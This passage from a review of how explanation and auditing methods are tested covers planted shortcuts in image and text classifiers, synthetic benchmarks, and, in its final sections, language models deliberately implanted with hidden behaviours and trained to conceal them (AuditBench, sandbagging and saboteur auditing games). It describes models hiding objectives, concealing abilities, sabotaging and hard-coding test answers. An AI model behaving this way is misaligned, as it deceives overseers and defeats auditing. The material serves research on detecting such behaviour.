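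Most participants were also not practitioners. Twenty-one described themselves as machine learning practitioners and 30 as machine learning researchers, while 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. Specialists might do better, although the data scientists in the census exercises give little reason to expect it.

### Making sure the tag is all there is to find

The ideal map $G$ is based on the assumption that the model ignores the bones when a tag is present. A high spurious score doesn't fully support this assumption, because it shows only that adding the tag is enough to change most predictions. If the model uses both the tag and the bones, a faithful map will highlight both and score lower on the detection measure.

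Zhou and colleagues made this kind of objection to a 2020 test in which Adebayo and others paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and treated the background as the only correct answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone. For their own test, they collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original picture predicted its label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or shifting the hue in one region. A model that doesn't use the alteration will be right about half the time, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it.

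The correct share of importance for the altered region is then nearly 100%. The measure is

$$\text{Attr}\% = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the region. A map of random scores would give a region covering 40% of the image about 40% of the importance. SHAP, the best of the five methods, averaged 69% for regions of that size, which is roughly halfway between random and correct. The methods mostly failed to track the models' growing reliance on the alteration during training, and none was consistently good at picking out less visible alterations, where people most need help.

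Saliency maps also tended to show a watermark's presence better than its absence. A model can reject an image because it has no watermark, but a map has no obvious way to highlight something that isn't there. Attention weights did worse. In beer reviews with random labels, the researchers changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The models classified over 97% of reviews correctly, yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

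Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, in effect ran many dry runs on text. They inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments and used those words to set the label by one of three rules. In the simplest, a single word decides the label. In the second, that word counts only if another inserted word is also present. In the third, the order of two inserted words decides the label. Real classifiers learn similar patterns. For example, some classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone would mean nothing.

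Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the rule. Models trained with the planted words were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts containing them, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the rule's words that a method ranked at the top. Below are some results on short film reviews for BERT, a transformer-based language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

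| Method | Model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient size | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No method is best for both models. With a two-word rule, a precision of 0.5 usually means that the method found one word and missed the other, which would mislead a developer about what the model had learned. Small choices greatly affected precision. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient for each word, instead of taking their overall size, cut it from nearly perfect to below 0.5.

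The best results are much better than anything in the X-ray study. Text may be an easier case, because people can easily notice a strange word at the top of a list even if they weren't looking for it. But Bastings and colleagues did not test that with people, and every text in their test contained the shortcut.

### Why clean models raise false alarms

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, later tested the false-alarm result more directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above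 cats, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs in the test images.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark roughly doubled the importance assigned to that area, however the network had been trained, and explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained 2% to 3%. The area received even more importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any model, produced similar maps.

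Clark and colleagues also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that high values meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed as well as before. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever is bright or sharply outlined in the test image.

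That would explain much of the X-ray study. A white tag stands out on a dark background, so explanations highlight it whether or not the model relies on it. A blur removes edges, so explanations hardly show it. Tests that use conspicuous shortcuts would also make the methods look better than they are, which may partly explain Zhou and colleagues' 69% for SHAP.

A watermark can, however, affect a network that has not learned it as a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on ordinary test images but 0.87 when half the images had one. An explanation that highlights the watermark may therefore be partly faithful to what influenced the output. It would still mislead someone looking for shortcuts, who would then try to fix a model that had not learned one. The experiments used one standard type of image network and default settings, and other combinations could behave differently.

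Looking inside the network does not necessarily avoid the problem. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head (one of 144 components that determine which parts of the image the network uses) that concentrated on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled this head in a diagnostic model, 4.9% of predictions changed for those images and 5.2% for the rest. Disabling two more suspicious heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They infer that other parts of the network must also carry the information. An equally good explanation is that the diagnoses didn't depend on the text. They first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs but not yet on X-rays, so it may just respond to high contrast. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

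### Confirming a suspicion and finding an unknown flaw

Adebayo and colleagues give practical advice for each kind of explanation, all of which assumes that the user already suspects a particular signal. To confirm that a model relies on a visible tag, the user can take an image that has the tag and compute a saliency map for the class linked to it. With TCAV, the user supplies the tag as a concept, and with influence functions, the user starts from a tagged image. Because saliency maps can raise false alarms, their results also need a simpler check, which is to add or remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

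The main difficulty in finding an unknown flaw is thinking of possible flaws to check. Someone could look through maps of hundreds of images, hoping that a few contain the shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that this requires experts to review large sets of maps by hand. It presents a generator that edits chest X-rays so that developers can test for shortcuts, but a person still has to decide which edits to try.

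*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a wrong prediction back to the training images. A model had learned to tell sheep from cows partly by a red patch planted in those images, and it classified a sheep without a patch as a cow. A saliency map of that photograph couldn't show the patch because the photograph didn't contain one. The method instead finds the training images that most influenced the prediction, then the pixels in them that mattered most, which in this case were the patch. This goes beyond the 2022 advice because nobody had to supply an image containing the shortcut. However, the method needs an error to start from, and a hospital that tests a model only on its own tagged X-rays may not see one.

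*UNMASK* (2026) first collects cues that a text classifier might rely on, then screens them on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. For instance, a film-review model may treat "Oscar" as a sign of praise. The screen checks whether the model labels negative reviews as positive more often when they mention an Oscar. Only cues that pass go on to a more resource-intensive step, which generates edited texts to test whether the cue causes the prediction.

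Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use an AI agent to run the whole search for what an image model relies on. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an answer, then generates or edits pictures to test it. Once it has a conclusion, it creates new images that should score high if the conclusion is right and others that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't clearly differ, it starts again using the evidence so far, usually finishing within two to four rounds. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational setting, then narrowed this to a child interacting with the bear.

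Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependence, much as other researchers implant behaviours in language models to test auditing tools. The agent's answers improved with each round of self-checking. It also found dependences that nobody had planted. CLIP, a widely used image model, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars relied on the presence of a crosswalk.

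The agent does not need a list of suspected features, and it tests its guesses by experiment, so a bright tag cannot distort its findings the way it distorts a saliency map. But the planted dependences were artificial. Each test model combined an object detector with a second detector for an attribute such as colour or background, and lowered its score when the attribute was missing. The agent can also find only features that it can describe in words and an image generator can draw, so it may miss a scanner's faint noise pattern in an X-ray.

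## Synthetic data on which the right explanation can be computed

Researchers who plant a hospital tag know where part of a correct explanation should be, but not how much importance the explanation should assign to the bones. To grade a whole explanation, they need the correct score for every part of the input, which they can calculate if they generate the inputs themselves.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated pictures of cartoon birds. Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and each part comes in several versions, such as three kinds of eyes and nine tails. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 chosen at random serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The software can redraw any picture without the beak, so researchers can see how much the model's output depended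 on it.

In photographs, researchers usually cover the beak with a plain patch instead. The model was not trained on such pictures, so the patch itself may change its output. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. Such a bird may fit more than one species, so they treat every species that has all the remaining parts as correct.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

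Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this test in 2026 to three other kinds of data. They define the true importance of a component $S_j$ as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the complete input and $f(x \setminus S_j)$ is its output without the component. If a model gives a species a score of 0.9 when the wings are present and 0.3 when they are missing, the wings have an importance of 0.6.

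For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and kept only 47 species, because some differed only in colour. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 values. To remove the wings from a sequence, they erased them from the silhouette and retraced it, measuring from the same centre.

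For tables, they generated rows of three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. A row gets a positive label if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

A row cannot simply lose a number, so the researchers lower it by one step and record the change in output.

They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately. The table gives the average overlap between each method's scores and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of data.

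| Method | How it produces scores | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the size of the derivative | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up derivatives on the way from a blank input to the real one | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | Traces the difference from a blank input back through the network | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values from sampled groups of features | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
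| LIME | Fits a linear model to altered copies | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | Hides random areas and averages the effects | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | Estimates Shapley values for sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | Estimates Shapley values for regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | Learns decision rules from similar generated cases | – | – | 0.78 |

No method comes close to the correct explanations on silhouettes or time series, but the ranking of the methods on silhouettes means little. LIME has the lowest overlap there but the best results on the other two measures. One of these tests whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. LIME does well on it (0.93, where 0.5 is chance) partly because it first divides the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background, so it can score well without identifying which part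 of the bird mattered. The true scores also spread a part's importance evenly over all its pixels, so a method that highlights only the edge of an important wing is penalized.

The gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows largely from how the researchers defined the right explanation. A change of 0.01 is so small that $g$ is almost a derivative, which is what the gradient method calculates. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0.1. In the labelling formula, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 to the sum and $x_3$ only about 0.02. But the sine curve is flat at its top, so lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering $x_3$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0019. By this measure, $x_3$ would be about 30 times as important as $x_1$ to a network that has learned the formula. That is correct if the user wants to know the effect of a tiny change. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP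 compare the whole value with a blank input, so they can disagree with $g$ without being wrong.

KernelSHAP's performance collapsed on time series because it treated each of the 1,251 points as a separate feature, although neighbouring points on an outline are closely related. On silhouettes, the researchers gave it only 25 samples per explanation, against 1,500 for LIME. These results are a good reason to avoid running the software that way, but they are weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves.

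### Two other tests from 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) derives the correct explanation from the formula that generated the labels instead of from the trained network. Each row has 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. Katakam scores each feature by its effect in the formula and compares five explanation methods with those scores. The new method, AGOP-IxG, filters the network's gradient to keep the directions in which the output regularly changes across the training data.

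The filter works well by this standard. AGOP-IxG gave irrelevant features 7% of the total importance on a linear formula, 24% on a nonlinear one and 40% on one with interactions, while SHAP gave them 16%, 41% and 50%. LIME ranked the features almost as well as AGOP-IxG on the linear formula but was the worst of the five methods on the other two.

However, the network may have used some of the irrelevant features. Katakam added random errors to the labels, and the network learned its training data perfectly, including the errors, but reached only 84% to 85% accuracy on new data for the two harder formulas. If it memorised the errors using irrelevant features, a method that credits those features describes the network correctly, and the filter hides correct information. Katakam accepts this for misclassified rows and leaves them out of the scores, but a network can also use irrelevant features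 in rows it classifies correctly.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examine a series of improvements to integrated gradients, but have no computed correct explanation to compare them with. Integrated gradients normally follows a straight line from a black image to the real one, so dark pixels hardly change along the way and get almost no credit. Other researchers had used image generators to start from noise and follow a curved path, and reported large gains. Kavak and Wachinger varied the starting image and the path separately, on photographs from three datasets. A straight line from random noise did significantly better than one generator's paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and never significantly worse. Against the other generator, it won 23 comparisons and lost 5. Averaging over 16 noise images gave the best results of all the methods on seven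 of nine measures.

They use three proxies for a correct explanation: whether the classifier's confidence falls when they replace the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, whether the map highlights the object, and whether the map changes with the class being explained. No single measure is enough. An older method called deconvolution put its brightest pixel on the object 78% of the time, yet its maps for two different classes were practically identical. The classifiers had also not been trained on photographs with patches of average colour, so the removal measures have the weakness that Hesse and colleagues designed their birds to avoid. The results are therefore better evidence that the generators are unnecessary than that the winning method is faithful.

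### A feature that helps the model but says nothing about the label

Katakam's truth concerns the data, while $g$ concerns the model. The two can differ even when the model is perfect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with two features. One contains a signal plus noise, and the other contains only the noise:

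$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

The two inputs could be microphones, one near a speaker and one that picks up only the hum of the room. Let the signal and the noise each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be the signal.

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | SHAP score of $x_1$ | SHAP score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
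| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than guess. A model given only $x_1$ is right at most 75% of the time, because $x_1$ is 0 in half the cases and the signal could then be either value. But a model that uses $x_1 - x_2$ is always right. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor because it is unrelated to the label but lets the model remove noise from a feature that is related to it.

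The table uses the common form of SHAP, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. In the second and third rows, it gives all the credit to the feature that carries no information about the label. Shapley values that take the known features into account still split the credit equally in those two rows. Removing $x_2$ by replacing it with its average of 0 also makes it look important, because the model is left with $x_1$ alone and its accuracy drops.

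Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for several methods on a similar problem with continuous noise. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision) all gave the suppressor some importance. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not solve this, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

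A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the microphone example, the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this approach to nonlinear models.

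### Should explanations describe the model or the world?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, because people might otherwise draw wrong conclusions from it. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to adjust for this. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age might reject the model, or conclude that age affects disease risk. An auditor who finds a high score for sex in a hiring model might suspect discrimination when the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

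Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to models that people can read directly, including GAMs. The weights in the microphone model are visible, but a reader who doesn't know how the data arose could still take $x_2$ for a sign of the label. Haufe and colleagues also reject removal tests as a check on correctness, because these tests credit suppressors too.

The main reply is that many users do want to know about the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared marginal Shapley values, which ignore the known features when filling in unknown ones, with conditional values, which take them into account. The researchers trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and then replaced the top-ranked features with average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.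 Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. For example, they gave body mass index some importance in a mortality model that did not include it, because it correlates with waist size and other features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a minimal example, in which a model returns $x_1$ and the conditional method also credits a correlated $x_2$.

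But when Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A biologist studying this response cares about the genes and not about the particular model, which may have picked one gene from a correlated group almost arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on what the explanation is for. However, their conditional values still credit $x_2$ in the microphone example, so they do not meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement.

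The disagreement is partly about what it means to change a feature. If someone makes the room noisier, both microphones pick up the extra hum, the model subtracts it, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ at all. But if the second microphone breaks, the predictions go wrong. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know that, and an explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero would hide it. Haufe and colleagues are right that a high score does not justify a claim about the disease or the job applicant, but the score may still be correct as a description of the model.

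### Why SHAP scores can't reveal what a small change would do

Some methods give no reliable answer even to a user who asks only about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

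The proof makes two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, with some baseline inputs outside the range the user is asking about. Second, for any given behavior within that range, the possible models must include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

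For example, if a lender's model uses only income, completeness alone determines the score, which is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline. If the output and the average are both 0.6, the score is 0. The model's output could still rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat near her income, because its outputs for very different incomes can bring the average back to 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

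Suppose a user tries to decide from the scores whether the model behaves in one way or another, such as rising or falling with income. Sensitivity is the probability that the user's rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence, each taken for the least favourable model. Under the assumptions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

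A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The guarantee has to cover every possible model, so the theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could predict how a network's output changes when one feature changes. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than chance in almost all the tests. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

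The theorem covers only users who rely on the scores, and a user who can run the model has another option. To learn what happens when income changes slightly, she can change it slightly and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for checking whether a feature matters within a given range by trying $n$ random values. The check never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect there, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

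$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect that counts, $\delta$ is the size of the range, and $L$ is a limit on how steeply the model can change. The fraction is the chance that one random value exposes the effect in the hardest case. If it is 0.1, 22 random values are enough for a 90% chance of exposing it. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when several features vary together. For ten watermark pixels, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs.

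Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their true scores from direct queries of this kind, so the theorem does not undermine those scores. Users who could always make such queries would hardly need an explanation method for this purpose, but on real data they often can't remove part of an input without making it unrealistic.

Direct queries also don't help with the problem of ranking features that nearly duplicate each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different duplicates, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them.

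### What removing one part at a time misses

The score $g$ can also mislead when features are redundant. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing just one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero, even though removing both would change the output completely. Shapley values would split the credit between them, and a test based on $g$ would mark that as an error.

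Features that work together cause the opposite problem. In the earlier loan example, removing income lowers the score by 0.30 and removing debt lowers it by 0.25. These drops add up to 0.55, although the two features together raised the score by only 0.40, because both drops include the 0.15 that depends on having both features.

The bird data make the first problem likely. The 50 species come from 2,592 possible combinations, so few of them closely resemble each other. If the species were chosen at random, the other four parts would still identify a bird without eyes about 96% of the time, and a bird without a tail about 86% of the time. An ideal classifier would stay certain after most single removals, so $g$ would be zero. When a real network's output falls, $g$ describes how that network behaves rather than what the task requires.

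Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-removal test treats the model as if it handled each part separately. They reply that most explanations also give each part a separate score, so a test of combinations would require information the explanations do not contain. That doesn't settle which separate score is right when parts overlap. They also test groups of parts, for example by keeping only those an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Researchers still use both kinds of test, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). Five parts have only 32 combinations, so researchers could also draw all of them and calculate exact Shapley values, though they would then have to justify the Shapley rule for dividing shared credit.

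### Whether the results carry over to real data

The methods rank differently on different kinds of generated data. The gradient matches the truth almost perfectly on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table but poorly on their silhouettes. Katakam's results also changed on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. For this test, Katakam blanked out the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on the income data and third on the credit card data. The differences were tiny, and the test judged an overall ranking of features instead of explanations for single rows. The real-data results therefore don't clearly reverse the earlier ranking, but they don't show the large lead that AGOP-IxG had on generated data.

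Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with photographic backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is some reassurance about backgrounds, but not about the messy relations between features in medical or financial records, where suppressors could matter. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the practical effect of suppressors on explanations as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. In the cat and dog photographs of Clark and colleagues, uninformative watermarks could have acted as suppressors, but the importance of the watermarked area depended far more on whether the test image contained a watermark than on how the networks were trained.

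Haufe and colleagues consider generated data more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method credits the wrong feature in a simple case where the right answer is known, people need a good reason to trust it in a harder one. A method that succeeds may do so only because the case is simple. Even a method that passed every such test might not help people make better decisions, as studies of fraud analysts show. One compromise is to keep most of the input real and generate only the part that determines the label. Haufe and colleagues cite work that added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so the researchers knew where the lesions were and the rest of the scan kept its natural complexity.

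## Language models with implanted behaviours

Researchers can calculate the correct importance of every number in a generated row, but nobody can do this for every word in a prompt. For language models, researchers use a compromise similar to adding artificial lesions to real brain scans. They train one unusual behaviour into an ordinary model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can identify it. The right answer is a sentence, such as "the model flatters every user", instead of a set of scores. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

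### Games with human auditors

Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents playing the same game. A single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its activations found the objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse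 on a new one.

Human auditors have had mixed results with other models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly, and two after gaining more access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent classified all five models correctly. But the three saboteurs among them had not been trained to hide, and the agent's own report flagged only one of them because its overall summaries left out evidence from individual conversations. Both games included too few models to show which tools are generally useful.

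### Fifty-six models and one investigating agent

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. One model invents citations about AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

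Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having it. They then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger version of the training, which gave four models for each behaviour and 56 in all. In their March 2026 summary, they reported that the document-trained models had admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this training and on about 2% after the stronger version.

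The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the implanted behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

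Ten guesses are generous, because an auditor could list flattery or excessive agreement for almost any chatbot without investigating it. The comparison between tools is therefore more informative than the success rates.

### Varied prompts helped most

The table gives the success rates across all 56 models for the set-ups that don't read activations.

| Extra tool | What it provides | Success rate |
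|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, varied prompts | The model's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| User messages, varied prompts | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Started replies, varied prompts | Replies whose first words the tool has already written | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | The agent must write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
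| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations by another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A normal reply beside one with the activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model writes up to 100 different prompts at once and the agent receives all the results. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The 58.0% success rate for text completion with varied prompts depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviours. The method succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are equal in size, the rate for models trained with conversations must have been only about 31% on average. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may readily show it when asked to continue a document, but a real model may have acquired an unwanted behaviour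 quite differently.

### Activation-reading tools on easy and hard models

Three of the tools read activations. One uses a sparse autoencoder, and another is the activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues, which gives written answers to questions about activations. The third, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the network directly into the words they would make most likely as output. Sheshadri and colleagues group these with two steering tools, which change activations, and give an average for all five.

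| Behaviour implanted with | Training not to disclose | Five internal tools compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Roughly unchanged, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The first group is the easiest to audit and the last is the hardest. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best tool did only 2.1 points better.

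The average hides large differences between tools. On the easiest models, honesty steering scored 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracles and the other steering tool did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall on any group of models.

The gain on the easiest models may also be partly due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, all with the weaker training, and included those models in the reported results. Six of the 14 models in the first row had therefore been used for tuning, while none of those with the stronger training had. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the second row also contains six such models and shows no clear gain. But each row has only 14 models, so a difference of a few points could easily change with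 another choice of behaviours.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

One of the models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool runs the model on 50 general prompts, picks out the strongest components of its activations and returns their labels. For this model, the labels included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. In a successful run, these labels led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the model showed a bias against regulation that it didn't show in other fields.

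The tool uses the same 50 prompts each time, so the eight runs that failed had essentially the same evidence as the eight that succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool's output contains the evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. The agent did better on this model with other tools than with the sparse autoencoder, finding the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that generate varied prompts. This model was also one of the 12 used for tuning.

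One of the three causes the researchers identify for the gap is that agents hardly use some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could write the opening words of a reply often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Generated prompts helped so much because they made up for work that the agents could have done themselves but didn't.

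Misleading output also distracts agents from better lines of inquiry. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents then pursued those faults. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found the animal welfare behaviour, in which a model withholds information that might help someone harm animals, in 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

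The remaining cause is that agents struggle to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model writes programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder produced a label close to this behaviour, about input and output formats in competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about coding puzzles. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery, much as data scientists saw the spike in income at age 38 and explained it away.

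A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But some failures come from the evidence the tools provide. No internal tool helped the agent discover that one model favours Anthropic researchers, perhaps because general prompts don't trigger this behaviour. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

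### Whether the models have the behaviours they should have

All these scores are valid only if each model has its stated behaviour. If a model doesn't, an agent that reports nothing unusual is marked wrong, and one that guesses the stated behaviour by luck is marked right. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios, and every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

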